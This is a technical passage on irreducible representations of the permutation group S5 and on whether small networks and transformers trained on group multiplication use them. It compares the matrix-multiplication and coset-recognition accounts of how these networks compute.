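The five points of S5 have squared length 4/5 in four dimensions, so their variance is 1/5 in every direction. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it cannot rank these. It can find the subspace, but the axes it returns within it depend on noise or software details.

Cohen and Welling prove a version of this result for a space that holds several irreps, with equal variance inside each one and no correlation between different irreps. Two copies of the same irrep can be correlated. If a layer holds both ρ(g)a and ρ(g)b, for an irrep of real type, their cross-covariance is (a·b/d)I. Principal component analysis can then rank combinations of the copies by variance, but every variance still occurs d times. In a network trained on S5, the variances for the larger irreps would therefore occur in groups of four, five or six equal values. Wang (2026), in *Exact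 equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, describes using this pattern as a training target, with equal variance within each block rather than everywhere. *Group Symmetry and Covariance Regularization* (2011) similarly uses Schur's lemma to put every covariance matrix with a given symmetry into the same block form.

A set of vectors is a tight frame if the sum of their squared coordinates is the same along every direction. *Finite tight frames and some applications* (2008) shows that every orbit of a real irrep, and every finite union of such orbits, is a tight frame. The ρ-sets of Wu and colleagues are unions of this kind. For unit vectors, the sum equals the number of vectors divided by the dimension. *Harmonic cubic homogeneous polynomials such that the norm-squared of the Hessian* (2019) applies this formula to the simplex. For five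 vectors in four dimensions, the sum is 5/4.

A tight frame does not prove that a subspace is irreducible. *Frames generated by compact group actions* (2015) shows that permuting the entries of one vector can produce a tight frame for the whole of n-dimensional space, even though the line of constant vectors is invariant. The vector only needs the right balance between its constant part and its zero-sum part. For five objects, one such vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 5), whose constant part is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and whose zero-sum part is (−1, −1, −1, −1, 4).

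The covariance result also holds only if the inputs are sampled evenly. Cohen and Welling note that photographs show faces upright far more often than upside down. Suppose that in S5, object 5 stays in place in half of the inputs instead of a fifth, and moves to each of the other four places equally often in the rest. The variance along p₅ rises from 0.2 to about 0.31, while the variance in the other three directions falls to 0.125. Principal component analysis would pick out p₅, but only because of the sampling. The full multiplication table of S5 contains every permutation equally often in each input position, so the problem doesn't arise there.

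### Multiplying from one side or from both

So far the subspace has been a single copy of the irrep. The 16-dimensional matrix-entry block of the standard representation contains four copies, one for each column of ρ(g), because multiplying on the left by ρ(h) acts on each column separately.

Splitting the block into columns is one of infinitely many ways to split it into copies of the irrep, all equally valid under left multiplication. For any fixed nonzero vector w, the vectors ρ(g)w give a copy of the irrep, and any four linearly independent choices of w split the block completely. Under right multiplication, the rows can be replaced in the same way.

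Multiplying on both sides, which takes ρ(g) to ρ(h)ρ(g)ρ(k)⁻¹, mixes both the rows and the columns. For an irrep of real type, such as any irrep of S5, these multiplications preserve no smaller nonzero subspace of the block. The pairs (h, k) form the product group S5 × S5. Higgins and colleagues cite the theorem that the irreps of a product of two groups are exactly the tensor products of their irreps. A tensor product of two d-dimensional spaces can be viewed as the space of d by d matrices, with one group acting on the left and the other on the right. The block has this form with d = 4, so it is a single irrep of dimension 16. It is also entangled under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, because both factors of the product group act on it and neither acts alone on any part of it.

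Left and right multiplication are both symmetries of the task a network learns when it computes ab. Replacing a with ha multiplies the answer by h, and replacing a with ak⁻¹ and b with kb leaves the answer unchanged. But a trained network need not use the whole block. In the networks that matched the account of Wu and colleagues, a vector shared by the neurons determines which of the infinitely many copies of the representation is used for the left input. The group does not determine which copy this is, so it can differ between training runs.

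### Smaller groups can split an irrep

An irrep of a group can split when only a subgroup acts, because fewer matrices have to preserve each piece. For example, the copy of S4 in S5 that leaves object 5 in place also fixes p₅. The vectors orthogonal to p₅ have a last entry of zero and four other entries that sum to zero, and they form the standard representation of S4. The four-dimensional irrep of S5 therefore splits under S4 into a one-dimensional piece and a three-dimensional piece.

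| Permutations allowed | Number | How the four real dimensions split |
|---|---|---|
| All of S5 | 120 | 4 |
| Even permutations (A5) | 60 | 4 |
| Those that leave object 5 in place (S4) | 24 | 3 + 1 |
| Maps x → ax + b modulo 5, with a not zero | 20 | 4 |
| Those that keep objects 1, 2, 3 apart from 4, 5 | 12 | 2 + 1 + 1 |
| Powers of one five-cycle | 5 | 2 + 2 |
| The identity and (12) | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 |

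A subgroup can split the space even when a smaller one does not. The space stays irreducible under the 20 maps x → ax + b because these maps can send any ordered pair of distinct objects to any other. It splits under S4, which has 24 elements, because S4 never moves object 5.

Irreducibility is therefore relative to a set of transformations. If a data set contains only multiplications by permutations that leave object 5 in place, the coordinate along p₅ never changes, so it is a valid one-dimensional feature for those data. Higgins and colleagues likewise define disentangling relative to a chosen decomposition of the group, but leave open how a learning system should find a useful one.

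### Irreducibility as a property of a distribution

The definition of Engels and colleagues doesn't mention a group. For them, a feature is a function f that assigns a vector to each input in some subset, and the feature is active on that subset. It is reducible if some rotation or reflection R and some shift c split its coordinates into two parts,

Rf + c = (a, b),

whose joint distribution p(a, b) meets at least one of two conditions:

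- The distribution is separable, meaning that a and b are independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The distribution is a mixture, meaning that b is exactly zero for some fraction w of the inputs, with w between 0 and 1, and this part of the distribution does not overlap with the rest.

Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of a separable feature. The two numbers always appear together but, in this idealised example, vary independently. A dog-breed feature might be a mixture, with a separate axis for each breed and only one breed present at a time.

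Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two measures of degree. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts, over all ways of splitting the coordinates:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is

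M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

Here the direction v and offset c define a hyperplane, a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the feature. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fall within a thin slab around any one hyperplane, where the tolerance ε sets the slab's thickness. A feature looks irreducible if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low.

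Engels and colleagues implemented both measures for two dimensions. They estimated the mutual information at 1,000 rotation angles and used gradient descent to find the slab containing the most points, with ε = 0.1. For larger groups of dictionary atoms, they scored the planes spanned by successive principal components and averaged the results. This works for a circle, like the one they found for days of the week. But a four-dimensional irrep would be tested only through its two-dimensional projections, and the choice of planes would be arbitrary because its variance is the same in every direction. They found few interpretable multidimensional features and list possible reasons, including that most such features may have more than two dimensions.

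### Rays and continuity

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describes an encoding as linear if the vectors of different features add up and a stronger feature gives a longer vector in the same direction. Neither property requires a feature to be one-dimensional. Each point of a multidimensional feature defines a ray from the origin, along which the meaning stays fixed and the intensity varies, and each ray acts like a one-dimensional feature. The whole resembles an infinite, continuous family of one-dimensional features in which no ray is privileged.

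Olah suggests continuity as one reason to speak of a multidimensional feature instead of several one-dimensional features that occur together. For example, if a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days look like samples from a continuous circle. Olah also asks whether some set of one-dimensional features is a particularly natural basis for the multidimensional feature.

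The five-point orbit looks like five ordinary features on both counts. It is discrete, since object 5 cannot be halfway between places 3 and 4, and the five rays through p₁ to p₅ stand out from all the others. In contrast, the sphere traced by a vector under rotations in three dimensions is continuous, and all its rays are equivalent. Olah offers this account as a working framework, with little confidence that its definitions will last.

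### Scoring the orbits

The mixture index gives a more exact comparison. As the tolerance ε shrinks to zero, the index of a finite set of equally likely points becomes the largest share of the points that lie on any hyperplane that does not contain them all.

For the five-point orbit, this share is 4/5, because any four of the points lie in a three-dimensional hyperplane that misses the fifth. For seven equally spaced points on a circle, such as the days of an idealised week, the share is only 2/7, because a line crosses a circle at most twice. For a uniform distribution on a sphere, it is 0, because a plane cuts the sphere in a circle, which has no area. As the number of points n grows, the share for a simplex, (n − 1)/n, approaches 1, while the share for a circle, 2/n, approaches 0.

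| Points | Dimension | Largest share in one hyperplane |
|---|---|---|
| Five points of the standard representation | 4 | 4/5 |
| Its 120 matrices | 16 | at least 4/5 |
| Ten points of the standard representation times the sign | 4 | 3/5 |
| Twelve corners of the icosahedron, from A5 | 3 | 5/12 |
| Seven points on a circle | 2 | 2/7 |
| Uniform sphere | 3 | 0 |

The bound for the 120 matrices comes from the fifth diagonal entry of the permutation matrix. This entry is zero for the 96 permutations that move object 5, so those 96 points lie on the same hyperplane.

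A score above zero is weak evidence by itself, because a hyperplane can always pass through a few points of a finite set. Engels and colleagues also give a stricter description of a mixture, as two features that cannot be active at the same time, and the five-point orbit meets this condition too. Let b be the coordinate along p₅, shifted so that it is zero at the other four points, and let a be the remaining three coordinates. Then only b is nonzero at p₅, and only a is nonzero at the other four points. Those four points form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, which can be split in the same way, as can the triangle that remains, until every part is one-dimensional. The seven points on a circle fail the strict condition, because a line through two of them leaves five points that do not share a value of a.

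The five-point orbit, however, is not separable. Its best split again isolates one point, and the two parts still share about 0.72 bits of information, which is the entropy of an event with probability 1/5.

Engels and colleagues give a one-hot code on a simplex as their example of a mixture, and the five-point orbit is such a code for the position of object 5. The feature is therefore reducible as a statistical feature, although it is irreducible as a representation. This follows from the two definitions, but Engels and colleagues do not test any feature of S5.

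No one could have identified the group from statistics of the points alone, because the five-hour clock of Kam and colleagues has the same simplex and therefore the same scores, even though the space splits under its rotations.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Take an angle θ, uniform on the circle, and store it as (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). Adding a fixed amount to θ rotates the plane of the first two coordinates and the plane of the last two separately, so the representation splits. Statistically the feature does not split. The points form a closed curve, and a curve cannot fill out the combinations that two independent, continuously varying parts would produce. A hyperplane meets the curve in at most four points, so the mixture index vanishes as well. All four combinations of the two verdicts are therefore possible:

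| Feature | As a representation | As a statistical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hour and weekday, one circle each | splits into two planes | splits (separable) |
| One continuous angle at two frequencies | splits into two planes | does not split |
| Place of object 5, under S5 | does not split | splits (mixture) |
| Direction in space, under 3D rotations | does not split | does not split |

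### Which meaning to use

The statistical meaning suits descriptions of which states occur. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give conditions under which one-dimensional atoms are the only efficient description. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, with non-negative coefficients, and that any 2K of the directions are far from linearly dependent. They prove that if every combination of K directions occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits the activations exactly. They also prove that no exact dictionary is sparser, and that any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

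Taken alone, the five-point orbit satisfies these conditions with M = 5 and K = 1. Its five atoms are therefore the unique efficient dictionary, even though the subspace is an irrep. A full circle centred on the origin cannot satisfy the conditions. A finite dictionary has finitely many sets of K directions, so some set would have to represent two points of the circle that span its plane. By the independence condition, the coefficients would then be a linear function of position over the whole circle. Opposite points would need coefficients of opposite sign, which violates the non-negativity condition.

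The group meaning is more useful for explaining a computation. Each of the five atoms can represent a state, such as "object 5 is in place 3", but multiplying by (34) turns this atom off and turns on the atom for place 4. Some permutation takes any atom to any other, so a rule for updating the state has to involve all five. The group meaning also identifies which directions an experimenter should replace together when testing what a subspace does, as Zhang and Li did when they moved whole subspaces from one hidden state to another.

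In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a definition closer to this use. They call a subspace a representation space if replacing its contents with those from another prompt always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The space is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular representation spaces and the model's answer stays the same when it processes them separately and adds the results. For the task of multiplication in a finite group, they connect this definition to irreducible representations. They did not adopt it as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, whereas the statistical tests can run on whatever an unsupervised search finds.

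## Do trained networks contain these subspaces?

A large enough network could multiply permutations in S5 without using irreps, by storing all 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries of the multiplication table. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, representation theory proves that a computation built from irreps gives the right product, but only experiments can show whether trained networks use it. In the most detailed experiment, Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered a network trained on S5, then repeated the analysis on other groups.

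### The task and the network

The input is an ordered pair of permutations (a, b), and the correct output is their product ab. The network gives each of the 120 possible answers c a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Assigning equal probability to all 120 answers gives a loss of ln 120, about 4.79. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that no linear map can turn the encoded inputs into the encoded product, so the network needs a nonlinear layer.

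Chughtai and colleagues used one such layer. Each permutation enters as a list of 120 numbers, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Two separate embedding matrices turn a and b into vectors of 256 numbers. A linear layer combines the two vectors into inputs for 128 ReLU neurons, and an output matrix converts their activations into logits. Since nothing nonlinear happens before the neurons, the researchers multiplied each embedding matrix by its part of the linear layer. Neuron i then computes

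ReLU(uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b)),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are lists of 120 weights, one for each permutation. These lists are functions on the group, so they split into matrix-entry blocks.

The researchers trained the network on 40% of the table, or 5,760 pairs, for 250,000 passes, and tested it on the rest. They also applied weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

Networks trained this way show grokking, which means they fit the training pairs early but do badly on the test pairs until much later, when test accuracy suddenly rises. The main S5 network memorised the training pairs in about 2,000 passes, but its test loss dropped sharply only between passes 87,000 and 120,000. The standard representation had already appeared in the logits around pass 50,000. The sum of the squared weights fell between memorisation and the drop in test loss, which suggests that weight decay was replacing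 the memorised table with a solution that has smaller weights.

### From adding angles to multiplying matrices

Nanda, one of the researchers on the S5 study, had earlier led an analysis of networks that add numbers modulo 113. For a few frequencies ω, the embeddings contained cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb), and the neurons contained cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)). The logit for each answer c was a sum of terms cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest at the correct answer. Chughtai and colleagues observe that these sines and cosines are the entries of rotation matrices ρ. The embeddings contain ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons contain ρ(ab), and each term of the logit is half the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹).

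This description can also apply to matrices that are not rotations of a plane. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is the character of abc⁻¹, and it reaches its maximum, d, when c = ab. If the description holds for S5, the weights should lie in the blocks of a few irreps, the hidden layer should contain the entries of ρ(ab), and the logits should be sums of characters.

### Measuring the weights

The researchers measured how much of a weight matrix lies in an irrep's block by writing each of the irrep's d² matrix entries as a column of 120 numbers. They then used QR decomposition to replace these columns with perpendicular columns of length one that span the same space. The inner products of the new columns with each neuron's weights give d² coordinates per neuron. The block's share is the sum of the squared coordinates divided by the sum of all the squared weights. The blocks are orthogonal, so the shares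 of all the irreps add up to 100%. For example, the function on S3 that is 1 at e and (12) and 0 at the other four elements has one third of its squared length in the constant block and two thirds in the standard block.

In an untrained network on S5, the expected share is d²/120, which is 13.3% for the standard representation and 0.8% for the sign. After training, the shares were very different:

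| Weights | Standard | Sign | All other irreps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left input | 93.0% | 6.95% | 0.00% |
| Right input | 93.0% | 6.95% | 0.00% |
| Output | 84.5% | 9.58% | 5.96% |

Each of these matrices could have rank 120, but Chughtai and colleagues report a rank of 17, with 16 dimensions for the standard block and one for the sign. They add that multiplying two weight matrices together favours low rank, which may be one reason the network used so few irreps.

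The shares show only that the rank of the input weights is at most 17. In the networks that matched the account of Wu and colleagues, the left-input weights for an irrep lay almost entirely within a single copy of it, which has four dimensions for the standard representation. A 93% share could therefore come from input weights that fill the whole block or only a quarter of it.

### Measuring the hidden layer

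Each active neuron has weights in the block of only one of the two irreps. Of the 128 neurons, 119 have weights in the standard block, seven have weights in the sign block, and two never activate.

A neuron's activation depends on both inputs, so it is a function on the 14,400 pairs. The entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) are functions on the pairs too, and the same projection gives their shares of the variance:

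| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The product accounts for only a ninth of the variance in the standard neurons. Most of the rest comes from the individual inputs a and b, because ReLU acts on the sum of a function of a and a function of b.

Chughtai and colleagues projected the activations onto the span of the entries of ρ(ab) and recovered the 4 by 4 matrices from this projection with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. They could not do this for irreps that the network had not learned. The error is so small partly because the projection had already removed everything else. The recovery shows that the neurons together cover all 16 entries. However, the output weights also pick up some of the other terms because, as the researchers explain in an appendix,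 the directions for ρ(ab) are not perpendicular to the directions for those terms.

This may explain why the logits fit the prediction less closely than the weights do. In the main network, the correlation between the logits and the character χ(abc⁻¹) is 0.767 for the standard representation and 0.509 for the sign. The two characters are orthogonal, so the squared correlations add, and the characters together explain 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Chughtai and colleagues list three other networks of this design trained on S5, in which characters explain only 39% to 60% of the variance.

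### Removing the subspace

A subspace can be present without being used, so the researchers also edited the network and measured the loss.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign of ab from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the neurons | no change |
| Replace the neurons with the exact entries of ρ(ab) | 0.0000007 |
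| Keep only the 17 main directions of the output weights | 12% lower |
| Keep only the other 6% of the output weights | 4.80 |

Removing the standard component raises the loss well above the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing, so the edited network puts high probability on wrong answers. Removing everything outside the two blocks slightly improves performance. The network therefore depends on the 11.3% of the standard neurons' variance that carries the product, not on the 77% that carries the separate inputs.

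These results are strong evidence that the standard block is present and that the network depends on it. But the researchers report the effect of removing all 16 directions together, which does not show how much damage removing just one would do.

They also leave open how the hidden layer gets from ρ(a) and ρ(b) to ρ(ab). For the sign representation, the answer is visible in the weights. Write s and t for the signs of a and b, each of which is +1 or −1. Up to scale, the sign neurons compute ReLU(s + t), ReLU(−s − t), ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s). The first two add up to |s + t| and the last two to |s − t|, and

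|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st,

which is twice the sign of the product. (The paper prints all four terms with plus signs, which would give a constant, but the output weights do have opposite signs for the two pairs.) Chughtai and colleagues expect that the standard neurons multiply matrix entries in a similar way, but they did not trace this calculation. Stander and colleagues dispute it and argue that networks of this kind recognise cosets instead.

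### Other groups and a second architecture

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cyclic groups with 113 and 118 elements, the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S5, S6 and A5. For each group, they trained four networks with the design above and four small transformers. The transformers take a, b and an equals sign as input and have one attention layer followed by 512 neurons. On average, the irreps that appeared in a network's logits accounted for more than 99% of its input weights in the first design and between 94% and 99.9% in the transformers.

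These averages are hard to interpret without knowing how many dimensions the irreps take up. If a network uses almost every irrep of its group, almost any set of weights would score close to 100%. The individual runs show how much this matters:

| Group and design | Irreps in the logits | Dimensions of their blocks | Share of left-input or embedding weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| S6, transformer | one five-dimensional | 25 of 720 | 99.97% |
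| S6, one hidden layer | sign and four five-dimensional | 101 of 720 | 98.96% |
| S5, one hidden layer | sign and standard | 17 of 120 | 100.00% |
| S5, one hidden layer | sign, both four-dimensional, one five-dimensional | 58 of 120 | 100.00% |
| A5, transformer | four-dimensional | 16 of 60 | 99.92% |
| A5, one hidden layer | both three-dimensional, four-dimensional, five-dimensional | 59 of 60 | 99.14% |

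The last row provides almost no evidence, because random weights would average 98.3%. The first row is the strongest result in the study, because the block of a single five-dimensional irrep covers 3.5% of the available dimensions but contains practically all of the embedding.

The editing experiments also worked best on the permutation groups. For S5, S6 and A5, keeping only the ρ(ab) terms in the neurons lowered the average loss in both designs. For the two cyclic groups, it raised the loss. In the transformers trained on the cyclic group with 118 elements, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 0.25, mostly because of a single run.

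The irreps a network learns vary with its random initialisation, even when the data and design are the same. The size of the hidden layer has little effect on whether networks use irreps. Chughtai and colleagues varied it from 32 to 256 neurons on S5, and every network that generalised used irreps.

### Deeper transformers during training

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained two-layer transformers on six groups, with 20 runs each. Two of the groups, S5 and the symmetries of a regular 16-gon, are non-abelian. Sivasankar tracked the neurons after the first attention layer to find when they begin to converge on the same irrep.

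For each neuron, Sivasankar averages the activation over all input pairs with the same product, which gives a function on the group. The next step computes how much of this function lies in each block and divides by d², so that large blocks have no advantage. The irrep with the largest result is the neuron's choice. On non-abelian groups, only irreps of dimension two or more can be chosen. If p is the fraction of neurons that share the most popular choice, and R is the number of irreps available, the score is

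(p − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R).

S5 has five irreps of dimension above one, so the study's threshold of 0.5 means that 60% of the neurons agree.

All 20 networks trained on S5 passed this threshold before they grokked and stayed above it for at least 500 steps. As a control, Sivasankar listed the 120 permutations in random orders and treated each list as a 120-hour clock. When the same activations were scored by the clock's frequencies instead of the irreps, they reached the threshold later in every run or never reached it. The difference remained when each score had to rise by the same amount above its level in untrained networks. The correction matters because untrained networks already score well above zero with the correct irreps. Of the 200 untrained networks that Sivasankar measured on S5, about one in twenty scored 0.4 or more, and the highest score was 0.49.

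The early timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because in all 179 runs that grokked, across every task in the study, the network had also memorised its training data before grokking. Many other things that change early in training would therefore also precede grokking. Sivasankar makes this point and withdraws the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that agreement between neurons causes grokking. The result for the symmetry group of the 16-gon no longer held after the equal-rise correction. About half of the signal there lay in one-dimensional irreps, which the score ignores, and the group has no irreps of dimension above two.

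For S5, the neurons' averaged activations had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions carry substantial variance) of 9.3 when the neurons first agreed, but 1.7 or less in every group by the end of training. Most neurons then had nearly the same averaged activation, and a single function cannot span a four-dimensional irrep. The rest of the subspace may survive at low amplitude or in another layer. The averaging also hides some neurons completely. If a neuron multiplies one entry of ρ(a) by one entry of ρ(b), its average is zero unless the column of the first entry matches the row of the second. Sivasankar did not edit the networks, so the study does not show that they depend on these neurons. It supports the claim that deeper transformers organise around an irrep of S5 while they learn, but not that the finished networks contain the whole subspace.

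### Longer products and other permutation tasks

A multiplication table combines only two elements. For products of k elements, Marchetti and colleagues prove that two-layer networks learn one irrep at a time when their weights start close to zero, but need a width that grows exponentially with k. They also construct recurrent networks that multiply the elements one by one, and deeper networks that combine neighbouring pairs in about log k layers. These constructions show what such networks can compute but don't establish what they learn in training.

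Language models learn to combine neighbouring permutations. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 permutations from S3 or S5, with the running product as the target after each step. Every model they could classify combined longer stretches of the sequence in later layers. Some also computed the parity of the product separately, in their early layers. In those models, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations, could recover the parity from the middle layers onwards. In the others, the probe could recover it only at the last layer or not at all, even though the models predicted the exact permutation, which determines the parity.

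A linear readout can separate even from odd permutations perfectly only if the activations contain the sign representation. Such a readout must have different averages over the even and odd permutations, and functions in every other block have equal averages over the two. Reading the full permutation does not require the sign representation, because the standard representation can place the 120 permutations at different corners of a polytope, and a linear classifier can pick out any corner. A parity probe therefore tests for one particular one-dimensional irrep, while a probe for the full permutation reveals very little about which irreps are present.

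Li and colleagues also plotted the activations of the models that compute parity separately. For S3, the six products sit at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even permutations on one triangular face and the odd permutations on the other. This is the shape expected from the sign together with one copy of the two-dimensional irrep. But S3 has no other nontrivial irreps, so anything left after removing the constant and the parity has to lie in the two-dimensional irrep's block. The only informative result is that the remainder fills two of that block's four dimensions.

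The plot for S5 is more suggestive. Apart from the parity axis, it shows one cluster in the centre and three around it. The clusters correspond to the position of object 1, with positions 4 and 5 merged. The five-point simplex of the standard representation looks the same from one angle, with two of its points coinciding at the centre. If the merged cluster is the central one, the model may contain the same two irreps as the main network of Chughtai and colleagues. But a plane can show at most half of the simplex's variance, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether the five positions are equally far apart in four dimensions.

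*PermuFormer* (Kvinge, 2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, pretrained on 306 tasks that involve permutations of two to eleven objects. For some tasks, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Linear probes could read a permutation's length, which is the number of pairs of objects in reversed order, before the model had written anything. They could read its parity only once the model had begun to write the intermediate steps. Kvinge finds this notable because parity is just whether the length is even or odd. But the two are uncorrelated over the group. In S5, for example, even and odd permutations have the same average length, 5, so a direction that encodes length doesn't help a linear probe read parity.

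*Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (Grigsby, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an infinite group, the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. The transformer takes a symmetry written as a sequence of reflections and predicts which reflections could come first or last in a shortest sequence for that symmetry. The researchers examined which parts of the input the model attends to, and the patterns led them to two small theorems about the group.

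None of these last three studies tested for irreps of dimension above one. Their successful probes cannot replace such a test, because every function on S5 other than a combination of the constant and the sign has some component in a block for an irrep of dimension above one. A test would check whether the activations concentrate in a few blocks, as Chughtai and colleagues did for weights, or whether multiplying by another group element maps the subspace into itself. For tasks other than learning multiplication tables, Zhang and Li came closest to such a test. In their recurrent networks trained on A5, new inputs rotated the averaged hidden states within a three-dimensional subspace.

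## Do the networks multiply matrices or recognise cosets?

The hidden layer of a network trained on S5 contains the matrix entries of the product, but a network could compute them in more than one way. Three teams reverse-engineered networks of the same design and reached different conclusions. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that it identifies the cosets the product belongs to, without multiplying matrices. Wu and colleagues then showed that the two earlier teams had each found part of the same structure. The question matters beyond this task because, as *Math for AI safety* points out, two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training found.

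Here x and y are the two input permutations, z is a candidate answer, and a and b are vectors.

### Three steps with matrices

The algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues works for any irrep ρ:

1. The embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. The output weights hold ρ(z⁻¹) for every candidate z, and the logit of z is the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), which is the character of xyz⁻¹.

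The trace is largest when ρ(xyz⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which happens at z = xy. If ρ maps only the identity element to the identity matrix, no other z ties with the correct answer. This holds for every irrep of S5 with dimension above one. The sign representation maps every even permutation to the identity, so it gives the same logit to all 60 permutations of the correct parity. Each irrep's logit is largest at the correct answer, so a network can run the algorithm with several irreps and add their logits.

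The third step needs no further nonlinearity, because the trace of a product of two matrices is a sum of products of their entries. For the standard representation there are 16 such products. When the researchers changed basis so that the hidden layer lined up with the entries of ρ(xy) and the outputs with the entries of ρ(z⁻¹), they found about 16 equal weights and values near zero elsewhere, the pattern a trace requires. Edits to the logits also supported this account. Keeping only the sign and standard characters lowered the loss by 70%, while removing the standard character raised it to 7.23, well above the 4.79 of uniform guessing.

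The second step has much weaker support, because the researchers traced the multiplication only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

### A neuron that checks one coset

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6 with the same design. They noticed in histograms of single neurons that a neuron's weights took only a few distinct values, each belonging to one coset of some subgroup.

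Their worked example is a neuron for the coset of permutations that send 1 to 5. The product xy sends 1 to 5 if y sends 1 to some number k and x sends the same k to 5. The neuron's weights depend only on these two facts:

| k | Left weight if x sends k to 5 | Right weight if y sends 1 to k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

(In their paper the left permutation acts first, so x and y swap roles.) The two weights cancel exactly when the two values of k agree, that is, when xy sends 1 to 5. If x sends 2 to 5 and y sends 1 to 4, the weights add up to 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron is active and xy cannot send 1 to 5.

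Of the 25 combinations, five add up to zero, ten to a positive number and ten to a negative one. ReLU also turns the negative sums into zero, so xy is not in the coset if the neuron is active, but may or may not be if it is inactive. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active on the ten combinations with negative sums. Together the two neurons compute the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only when xy is in the coset.

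The output weights use this information to rule out wrong answers. When the neuron is active, it lowers the logits of the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5, relative to all the others. If the network has such neurons for all 25 pairs (i, j), each checking whether xy sends i to j, it can rule out every wrong answer. Any wrong answer sends at least one object to a place where xy does not send it, so at least one neuron lowers its logit, while none lowers the logit of xy.

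The same construction works with cosets of other subgroups. The researchers first noticed the pattern in a neuron that used the 20-element subgroup of maps k → ak + b modulo 5. The subgroup A5 is an exception, because parity alone cannot identify a permutation. Even so, every network also had at least two neurons that computed parity.

To test how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues defined the coset concentration of a function f for a subgroup H:

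C(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group).

The score is zero if f is constant on every coset. It can exceed 1 because the numerator is a sum, not an average. A neuron that ended up using the 20-element subgroup, which has six cosets, scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and less than 0.00001 after 130,000. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so the researchers could try them all. The trivial subgroup is uninformative because each of its cosets has one element, so any function is constant on them. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup. That is a weak condition, but the vast majority of these neurons scored below one millionth, which is hard to explain by chance.

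The networks also depend on these neurons. Removing every neuron with a score of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and reduced it only to 99% and 98% in the other two. Lowering the threshold to 0.00001 removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, but at least three quarters of the networks kept 100% accuracy.

### How far do the two accounts disagree?

Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. For the standard representation, the character of xyz⁻¹ is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus one. Each of these objects corresponds to one coset of the form "sends i to j" that contains both xy and z, so the number of shared cosets is the character plus one. Stander and colleagues prove a related result for other subgroups, so a correlation between logits and characters is not evidence for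 one account over the other.

They raise several further objections:

- They found no sign that the embeddings store the matrices of any irrep except the sign, or that the hidden layer multiplies them.
- Nothing in the matrix algorithm requires a neuron's weights to be constant on cosets.
- Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that share only a class of conjugate subgroups, which often use the same irrep, the average is about zero.
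- S5 has 156 subgroups but seven irreps. Neurons for one type of ten-element subgroup used either of the two five-dimensional irreps, depending on the run, although the researchers regard their behaviour as identical.

The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because functions that are constant on these cosets are matrix entries in suitable coordinates. In the 5 by 5 permutation matrix of x, the fifth row has a single 1, which is in column k if x sends k to 5. The left weight of the example neuron is therefore a weighted sum of the entries in that row, with coefficients 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The right weight is the negative of the sum with the same coefficients over the first column of the matrix of y.

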